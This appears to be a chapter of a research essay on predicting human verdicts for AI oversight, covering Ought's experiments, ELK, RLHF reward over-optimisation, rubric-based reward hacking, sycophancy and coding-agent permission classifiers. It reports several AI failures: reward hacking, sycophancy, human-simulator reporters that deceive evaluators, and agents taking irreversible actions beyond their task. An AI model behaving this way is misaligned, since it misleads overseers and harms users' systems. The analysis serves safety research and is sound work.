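### Predicting considered verdicts from quick ones

Both of Christiano's proposals need predictions of the judgements a person would reach after careful thought. Ought and researchers at Oxford tried to produce such predictions. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a talk on the project, Owain Evans connected the work to an agent that takes whichever action would get the most approval after slow judgement. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) reports the results.

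Volunteers did two tasks. In the first, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi's rough estimates, they judged without looking anything up whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the second, they could search the web while judging whether statements by politicians and journalists were true. The statements and correct answers came from the fact-checking site Politifact.

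Each answer was a probability. On the Fermi task, people had 15 seconds for a quick answer, then 60 more to revise it and another 180 to revise it again. On Politifact, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The "slow" judgements took a few minutes at most, far less than the five hours Ought had given as an example. The team collected 18,577 Fermi judgements from 619 people and 7,974 Politifact judgements from 594.

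The algorithms had to predict slow answers that the researchers had held back. The researchers also removed most of the slow answers from the training data to imitate a shortage of careful verdicts. In the harshest version, slow answers remained for only about 3% of person-question pairs. The table gives the mean squared error for some of the methods, where lower is better.

| Forecast of a person's slow answer | Fermi, all slow answers | Fermi, about 3% | Politifact, all slow answers | Politifact, about 3% |
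|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all answers to the same question | .098 | .114 | .123 | .127 |
| Collaborative filtering (SVD), as used to recommend films | .102 | .112 | .124 | .127 |
| Always 50% | .138 | .138 | .137 | .137 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | .216 | .216 | .242 | .242 |

Removing nearly all the slow answers made little difference on Politifact. This suggests that quick answers, which are easier to collect, could replace most slow ones, but the two kinds of answer were more alike than the researchers had hoped. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases where careful thought changes someone's mind.

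The regression did as well as anything else on the full data, although it ignored the wording of the question and who was answering. It was predicting something closer to the usual judgement of peers than to any one person's judgement. Evans and colleagues could not rule out that the best two-thirds of the participants were equally accurate.

The bottom row shows a forecaster that had every true answer and predicted that people would give it with full confidence. It did much worse than one that always said 50%, so having the true answers is not enough to predict what people will say.

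The researchers concluded that their data would probably not test the problem well. They recommended tasks that need more research, more answers from each person, and questions without a factual answer, such as how useful a book was to its reader. By the second half of 2018, Ought was concentrating on factored cognition, which divides a hard question into small pieces that people can supervise without knowing the whole.

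Language models have removed one of the main obstacles. The 2018 algorithms could make little use of a question's wording because they had fewer than 2,500 questions per task to learn from. Park and colleagues give a model an interview with the person and a new question, then ask it to work out why that person might choose each answer and then predict the person's choice.

Models have also become better at reporting how sure they are, which matters for a system that must decide when to ask its overseer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probability a model states for an event with the belief inferred from many of its responses. The stated probability has over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power for the best models, and much less for weak ones. These beliefs are about events, though, and a model that is well calibrated about them could still be overconfident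 about its overseer's judgement.

Forecasting the effect of long deliberation may be harder, because people change their minds as they meet new arguments. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tested simulators in the role of a person being persuaded, and used a language model to score how human the exchanges looked. Real people scored 80.0 and plain language models about 65. A simulator that tracked an explicit network of beliefs scored 81.3, so the weakness may be fixable. But a simulator can look human without reaching the conclusion a particular overseer would reach, and the digital twins were poor at capturing what distinguishes one person from another.

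### Is a good enough forecast as good as approval?

Christiano argues that if the predictor is strong, any failure must be either a bad forecast or a failure that would also have occurred under human oversight. For weaker predictors, he proposes a test using decisions that people make in a hurry or under emotional pressure. The test asks whether the machine predicts what those people would conclude after long deliberation better than their hurried judgement does. If it does, the objection to automating the decision becomes much weaker. This standard is fair because a person under pressure is also only approximating their own considered judgement.

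Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), another AI safety researcher, largely accepted the logic but doubted that the forecasts would be good enough when it mattered. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The mistake is reasonable given the data but absurd to the human. An overseer's values might likewise depend on something that made no difference in any earlier case.

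Small errors can also add up. Suppose the human would give an important warning in one round out of 100. A system that always forecasts the most likely reply will be right 99% of the time and will never forecast the warning. If the rounds are independent, there is a 63% chance that a real human would have given it at least once in 100 rounds. The system could instead stop and ask whenever it forecasts at least a 1% chance of a serious objection. But then it has to estimate probabilities as small as 1% accurately, and 100 reviews would contain only about one example of such an objection.

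Yudkowsky's most damaging point, made in passing, is that the human might behave differently if they had not seen the previous 99 rounds. Someone who supervises a machine all day may notice it drifting, but a reviewer who gets one case in 100,000 sees only that case and whatever context comes with it. Even if the machine predicts this reviewer's judgement perfectly, it could do something that the full-time supervisor would have stopped. Christiano's two categories, bad predictions and failures that ordinary human oversight would share, don't cover this failure.

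Christiano's main defence is that such failures should be mild. *Approval directed agents* argues that if Hugh rates actions carelessly, the result is a half-hearted agent rather than a hostile one. Even a weak reasoner can learn that Hugh dislikes losing control. This is fairly convincing for ordinary actions that Hugh understands, but less so when Arthur searches a huge number of actions for the one with the highest expected rating, since the search will tend to find actions that Hugh would overrate. Christiano recognises this problem and suggests choosing each step of Arthur's reasoning by approval too, so that Arthur never looks for Hugh's mistakes. One of his main worries in the essay is whether anyone can build a capable agent that way.

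### The human simulator

Some mistakes would remain however long people deliberated. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the predicted videos. A model learns to forecast their judgements, and the AI carries out a plan that the model predicts they will like. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while making the camera show a picture of it. People who saw the video would approve, so the forecast would be correct even though the diamond was gone.

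The AI must in some sense have represented the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. The report's question is therefore how to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions about what is really happening. The obvious method is to train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer. But two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One, the direct translator, puts what the AI has worked out into human terms, while the other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and nobody can label those cases correctly. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator even does better than the direct translator, because it copies the mistakes.

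*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats the human simulator as something to avoid, but the counterfactual loop aims to build one, since a perfect predictor of the overseer's verdicts is a human simulator. Christiano's earlier argument would count the stolen diamond as a failure that human oversight shares. That is true, but it means that perfect prediction secures only the overseer's approval, which the overseer may give even when the diamond has been stolen.

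Giving the reviewers more help doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having the person who planned the deception label the case, and having AI assistants improve people's understanding. In each case, they argue, a simulator of the better-informed human would fit the new labels just as well and fail wherever the AI still knows more. These are worst-case arguments, so they show that a method could fail but not how likely that is. One entry in a later competition, described in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, proposed rewarding reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening, because a human simulator has to give the same answers whether the diamond is safe or stolen if the videos are identical.

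Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and a model can learn how they arise, then every sufficiently capable agent will report what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent. The second result assumes that training does not favour any agent over others that perform equally well. Real training methods may favour some agents, and nobody knows whether they favour honest ones.

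A model might be able to predict the verdict of a better evaluator than any real one. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to each training example, then ask the model for answers that would suit a better evaluator. They trained a model on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. Its answers were even-handed 65% of the time, compared with 50% without the labels, although the original model scored 82% before any of this training.

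In the other experiment, a model checked simple sums and got some reward for agreeing with wrong answers, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. When asked for answers suited to an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model accepted 22% of wrong answers on average, compared with 48% without the labels. Three of the nine runs did not improve. In part of the training range, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it, so the model had seen evaluators who rewarded honesty. This made the task easier than predicting an evaluator who understands things that no human in the data understood.

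### Consent and responsibility

Even if the forecasts were perfect and the overseer understood every case, it would be odd to say that the overseer had approved. A surgeon may be certain that a patient would agree to an operation, but if the patient is awake, the surgeon still has to ask. Consent is something a person does, and it changes what others may do to them. A forecast of consent, however accurate, is evidence about the person and not the act itself. Goldfarb's point that people's wants are their own supports the same conclusion.

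When a bank clerk releases a payment, however, the bank mainly wants the right decision, so little seems lost if an accurate forecast replaces the clerk. The objection is much stronger when someone has a right to the actual verdict, such as a patient's right to consent or a defendant's right to have a judge hear the case.

The same difference affects responsibility. In the earlier example, no human judged about 9,999,900 of the ten million decisions. If one of those goes badly wrong, the overseer can't explain why they allowed it, because they never judged it. They still have real responsibility, but it is more like a manager's than that of someone who approved each decision. They can answer for adopting the system, for the probability of review they chose, and for the care they took over the cases they saw.

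Christiano applies the scheme to autonomous weapons, and thinks it would legitimately answer the most common human rights concerns if the machine passed the test against hurried humans. That seems too quick, because some critics want a person to have made the decision, and the test shows only that the machine makes the decision a careful person would make. Christiano worries more that such weapons could make killing much cheaper and less risky for the side that uses them.

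The best reply to this is that people can delegate. A programmer who switches on a classifier to approve a coding agent's commands has agreed to let it decide, even if they never see most of the commands. The classifier's authority comes from that decision, not from how accurately it predicts the programmer's judgement, and it lasts only while the programmer can revoke it. The system must therefore obey an instruction to stop even if it had predicted that the programmer would never give one.

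## Reward models and AI judges in the training of language models

Companies that train language models already use verdict predictors on a very large scale. A model in training writes far more practice answers than people could read, so the company collects human verdicts on a sample and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the verdicts people would give on the rest. It then adjusts the language model to score well on those predictions. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It resembles Christiano's approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest, though the human verdicts used to train a reward model are mostly quick.

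### From comparisons to scores

Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the developer fits the scores using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

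where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 1.1 more than B, e^(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 gives a predicted preference of 75%. A gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Only the gaps matter, since adding 10 to every score would change no prediction.

During fitting, each recorded comparison adjusts the scores. If the model gave A a 75% chance of being chosen and the rater chooses A, the gap between the two scores widens slightly. If the rater chooses B, the gap shrinks by three times as much, because the prediction was further from the rater's choice. These changes cancel out when raters choose A three times as often as B, so the gap settles at 1.1 if 75% of verdicts favour A.

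### Why optimising against a forecast differs from using it

Training then repeats a loop, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its original version.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the ideal result of this training loop. The probability of each answer becomes proportional to its original probability times e^(wr), where r is the answer's reward score and w is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write A or B, and A scores 1.1 more. With w = 1, the trained model writes A 75% of the time, which is how often raters prefer A to B. With w = 4, it writes A about 99%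 of the time.

A reward model rates answers that training has made more common because the model scored them highly, so the errors that matter are mostly overestimates. Goldberg's models of psychologists rated patients who had come to hospital for reasons unrelated to the ratings, and nobody altered a patient's test scores to suit the models. Some of those ratings were too high and others too low.

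A small example, adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows the effect. A language model gives a good answer to a question (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, that only the bad answer has. The good, mediocre and bad answers therefore get rewards of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. On ordinary output this reward looks reliable, because its correlation with quality is 0.82. Now suppose we draw n answers and keep the one with the highest reward, a simple kind of optimisation called best-of-n selection.

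| Answers drawn (n) | Average reward of the chosen answer | Average quality of the chosen answer | Chance of choosing the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 87% |

Choosing the highest-reward answer out of four improves quality, mostly by filtering out mediocre answers. Choosing from 100 usually finds the rare bad answer that the reward model scores highly. The reward keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so someone who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

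Random error alone would not cause the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a reward equal to true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Quality still rises with the reward, but more slowly, and if noise and quality have equal variance, half of any predicted gain is real. Quality falls only if the reward is wrong in a consistent direction about unusual answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on the optimised model's output.

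### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues studied how far optimisation can go before quality falls. Human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of human raters and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of the labels, then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

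They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. The gain in gold score closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α is how fast quality improves at first and β is how fast the damage builds up. The slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and disappears at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with ln d in place of d inside the brackets.

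Proxy reward models gave better gold scores when they were larger or trained on more comparisons, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Retraining the reward model on fresh verdicts from the raters during reinforcement learning should also help. Under some simplifying assumptions, doing so k times adds βd ln k to the final gain. People would therefore have to keep judging new kinds of answers as training begins to produce them.

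The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that they follow the same curve as reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues gave no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Optimisation helps until K is about as large as ln M. Beyond that, only more comparisons help, and very slowly. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit by about 40%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, √ln M explained 99% of the variation in the smallest proxy's best results. ln M fit almost as well, so the exact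 shape is uncertain, but both curves flatten quickly.

All of these experiments use another model as the standard of quality. They measure how far a proxy departs from that model's labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, and mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. More comparisons by the same fooled raters would not have corrected it, just as more comparisons would not help with the diamond in Christiano's vault.

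### From human comparisons to rubrics

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using contractors' rankings of answers to tens of thousands of prompts. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to one with 175 billion parameters without comparable training.

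Developers have since moved the human contribution further from individual answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic also introduced in 2022, answers are compared against written principles by an AI judge, a language model that gives the verdict a human evaluator would otherwise give. Many newer methods provide a separate rubric, or list of weighted criteria, for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last criteria, its reward is 0.7.

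| Method | Who sets the standard | Who gives the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | The raters, following the company's instructions | The raters on a sample, a reward model on the rest |
| Written principles | The company | An AI judge |
| Expert rubrics, such as those physicians wrote for the medical test HealthBench | Experts in the subject | An AI judge |
| Generated rubrics, such as those in the RubricHub collection | A language model working from reference answers | An AI judge |

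A rubric is an attempt to write down in advance how answers should be judged. An AI judge that follows the rubric checks only the listed criteria, whereas a human rater can also object to something nobody thought to list.

Rubrics have not prevented over-optimisation. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions using a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the weaker judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

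Yang and colleagues then tried ignoring a random selection of criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut would work every time. With about half the criteria ignored, the fall on science questions was 16 points, which is smaller but still large. Their stronger judge is also a model, and they acknowledge that its errors might change as the trained model changes.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates the judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. To find the mistakes, it compares the judge, GPT-4o mini, with a panel of three frontier models. On medical answers from before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and wrongly passed 10%. Of the criteria it newly marked as met during training, the whole panel rejected 39% at the start and 65% by the end. So a judge that made fairly few such mistakes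 on ordinary answers was wrong about most of the apparent improvements late in training. This is the clearest evidence here that a forecast can be accurate enough to use and still be a poor target for optimisation.

A better judge greatly reduced these mistakes. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the panel rejected only 15–21% of the new passes on medical questions, with no upward trend. But the answers still got worse in ways that the rubrics didn't cover. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

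Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is that it is easy to list the facts an answer should contain, but much harder to list every way it could mislead. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. This is consistent with the longer answers and additional false claims they observed, but they did not test the explanation by changing the weights. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses the same problem by trying to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

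### How often AI judges agree with experts

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared their panel with human experts in medicine and science. The three models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and is 100 when two graders always agree. Mahmoud and colleagues describe these scores as within the range other research reports for agreement between human experts. The best judges therefore seem to agree with an expert about as often as another expert would, at least on whether an answer meets a stated criterion. The comparison doesn't test whether the criteria were the right ones.

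Judges and experts may also make different mistakes even when the rate of disagreement is similar. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. A model can learn to exploit a bias because, unlike random noise, it raises the score predictably. The paper's examples include biases towards long answers and towards answers in which the model vouches for its own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that judges may give high scores to answers that merely claim to be correct. Often every answer to a prompt got full marks, so the scores couldn't be used to tell which one was better.

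Judges can also err by rejecting good work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Half the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements, and the reviews always contained the evidence. The judges caught at least 99% of the errors. But when a recommendation came with a detailed account of how it had been checked, some judges rejected more of the correct recommendations. In the worst case, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96%, an increase that a count of caught errors would not show. The rejection rates of two frontier models barely changed.

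Judges may also favour text like their own. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models rated their own output more highly because it was more familiar. That would make a judge from the same family as the trained model a poor choice, especially for work that people still do better, because favouring familiar text would steer training away from the human standard. For example, the research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's regular work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported average scores of 65% for the leading models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

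### Whose verdict does the model learn?

Two people who compare the same pair of answers typically agree 60–75% of the time. Suppose 75% of verdicts favour answer A. Each rater may be unsure and choose A three times in four, or three quarters of raters may always choose A while the rest always choose B, perhaps because B is shorter. In both cases, two raters picked at random agree 62.5% of the time and the score gap between the answers is 1.1, so a reward model trained on the pooled verdicts can't distinguish the two cases. It predicts the verdict most raters would give, and a language model optimised hard against it gives nearly everyone answer A. This matters little if the raters were only unsure, but if their preferences were fixed, a quarter of users consistently get the answer they like less.

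Raters may agree unanimously without having thought carefully. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), raters' direct answers are likely to reflect mostly fast, intuitive thinking. Raters may also lack the necessary knowledge. For example, deciding whether an injury was malpractice can take expertise in both medicine and law. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A reward model trained on such judgements will reward fluency and citations whether or not the content is right.

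Some verdicts submitted by human raters may come from language models. In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated that between a third and a half of the crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model. A rater who does the same when comparing responses submits an AI judge's verdict as their own, in place of the human judgement the developer paid for.

Models also learn to agree with people too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. If raters tend to favour answers that share their views, a reward model will score agreement highly and training will produce more of it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it endorsed obviously false claims. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models took the user's side more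 often than other people did, and users trusted those models more.

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six models, all now several generations old, judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. A simulated user then contradicted each answer. The models abandoned a correct answer in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in only 6.1%. These changes should lower accuracy by about 13 points, but the paper reports an average fall of 6.3 points compared with a separate run without contradiction. The size of the effect is therefore unclear, although all six models became less accurate.

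Jittham attributes this behaviour to training on human feedback but did not test that explanation. Harris and colleagues' experiment with simple sums is better evidence that such training can cause it, because the model accepted wrong answers more often after training that partly rewarded agreement. It is harder to establish how much of the sycophancy in commercial models has this cause, since they also learn from a great deal of human text in which people agree with each other.

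### Training on tired reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems could reinforce each other. Supervising an AI agent for hours is tedious, and people who do it gradually lose the attention and skill they need. They start approving plans because the explanation reads well. If the developer counts approvals as successes and trains on them, the agent will learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals is even less reliable. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as people sometimes approve work that is wrong or poorly checked.

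This position paper presents the loop as a possibility. The evidence that people favour fluent and agreeable output is reasonably good, but the paper does not show that any developer has trained an agent on careless approvals, or that the agent's output then made its reviewers more careless.

The argument depends on what kind of errors tired reviewers make. Suppose that attentive raters choose the better of two answers 75% of the time. If half of all raters are so tired that they choose at random, the better answer is still chosen 62.5% of the time, and the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers shrinks from 1.1 to 0.5. The better answer still scores higher, and more comparisons would make the estimate more precise. In one set of Aouad and colleagues' experiments, random noise changed about a third of the labels, and the results still followed roughly the same curve.

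If the tired raters always choose the more confident answer, and that answer is worse, it gets most of the verdicts and the higher score once they make up more than a third of all raters. As with Ought's quick judgements, collecting more verdicts would not help. Mitchell and colleagues' argument requires reviewers to defer to confident answers in this way, not merely to be careless, and the findings on fluency suggest that many do.

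One proposal is to use AI to help raters judge answers. A model could point out errors, look up facts or argue against an answer before the rater decides. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a version called debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. In its example, one model recommends a holiday in Bali and the other points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller can assess both points even though they might not have thought of them.

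Some evidence supports this reply. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, and in 2024 reported similar benefits for people reviewing code. Chen and colleagues' judges caught nearly every planted error, which also suggests that models would be useful assistants when the evidence is available.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help but doubt they are enough. People rarely read explanations closely, and an explanation can be wrong or lead a reviewer to settle on an opinion too early. Such tools supply knowledge, which is not what a tired reviewer mainly lacks. They would allow training on approvals only if developers checked those approvals against an independent measure of how well people were reviewing. They add that the move to AI feedback makes it harder to rely on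 human verdicts as a corrective.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* anticipated part of this disagreement. It suggests that debate would help a judge who can follow an argument and give up a mistaken belief to reach better verdicts than they could alone. With a weaker judge, the winning strategy might be to exploit the judge's biases with convincing but false arguments. The paper also suggests, though only as an intuition, that there may be a threshold of ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm. If so, assistance that improves a rater's verdicts early in a long shift could make them worse once the rater is tired.

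## Permission prompts in coding agents (2026)

Reward models replace human raters during a language model's training. In 2026, companies also began to replace human judgements of agents already in use. A coding agent works in a loop. A language model proposes a step, such as editing a file or running a command, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model. Some steps do lasting damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists agents from several companies, including Replit, Google, Anthropic and Cursor, that took irreversible actions on live systems outside the limits of their task.

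The usual safeguard was a permission prompt. Before running a command that could change something, the agent asked the user to allow or refuse it. In March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode for its agent, Claude Code, in which a second model answers instead of the user. OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for its agent, Codex. In August, auto mode became the default on Anthropic's main individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan (Anthropic, *Permission modes*).

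### What the second model decides

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the launch documentation, which says that a second model, a classifier, decides "whether the action matches what you asked for". This is different from deciding whether the user would click "allow". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that the user must have authorised the action, not just stated a goal it relates to. Anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

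The classifier's instructions treat permissions narrowly and prohibitions broadly. If a user writes "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history), the classifier still blocks it because the user hasn't named the branch. Naming the branch normally clears one action, but "don't push" blocks every matching action until the user lifts it. Blocking makes sense even when harm is unlikely, because a wrong block usually means one retry, while a wrong approval may destroy work. However, the classifier rereads the user's limits from the conversation, so a limit can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold.

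OpenAI's reviewer also considers the user's intent, along with how serious and how reversible the likely harm is. The table compares the two products, using Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Auto-review*. A sandbox limits the agent to certain files and usually blocks its network access.

| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that skip the second model | Most read-only steps and most edits inside the project folder | Anything the sandbox already allows |
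| What the second model receives | The user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its commands and their outputs |
| What it doesn't receive | The agent's explanations and the outputs of its commands | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| What follows a refusal | The agent looks for another way to proceed | The agent finds a safer way or asks the user |
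| When repeated refusals involve the user | After 3 in a row or 20 in total, prompts return | After 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, the agent's turn ends |

In auto mode, users can also write rules that always trigger a prompt, and certain tools ask the user directly, whatever result the classifier would have returned.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. When its engineers included the explanations and command outputs, the classifier got worse at catching overreach. People who read an agent's confident summary before answering a permission prompt don't have this protection, and Mitchell and colleagues had the same worry about tired reviewers.

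The user's approval is not always final either. A Codex user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which may refuse again if company policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Auto mode similarly never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. The user keeps formal authority over the agent because they can leave auto mode, but while they use it, whoever wrote the policy holds some of the real authority.

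### What approval rates reveal

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate isn't enough to establish that users approve commands without paying attention. The flawless loan officer in the first section agreed with the machine 90% of the time, and most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless. OpenAI's reviewer is a model, which doesn't get bored, and it approves about 99% of the requests it receives, a higher share than Anthropic's users approve.

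Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most permission prompts show a bare command on a single line. So people seem willing to exercise judgement when they get a question they can answer. But the gap between the two rates exaggerates the difference in attention, because a plan contains much more to disagree with, and someone who rejects one may only want a different design.

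Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, the text commands that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that users had not already turned off.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets nearly any program run without approval. The paper gives this as one reason to replace the prompts, since a safeguard doesn't protect anyone once frustrated users switch it off.

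*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script but not the script's contents, so reading the prompt carefully would not help much.

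### A planted dangerous command

To test whether people were really checking permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about the prompts. Approving the dangerous command did not run it, because only the displayed text had changed.

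The testers refused the commands 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

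Keeping both checks, so that a person could catch what the classifier missed, would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16, so the commands that the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise.

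Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains much of the drop, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so those who reached the fiftieth may have been less careful from the beginning.

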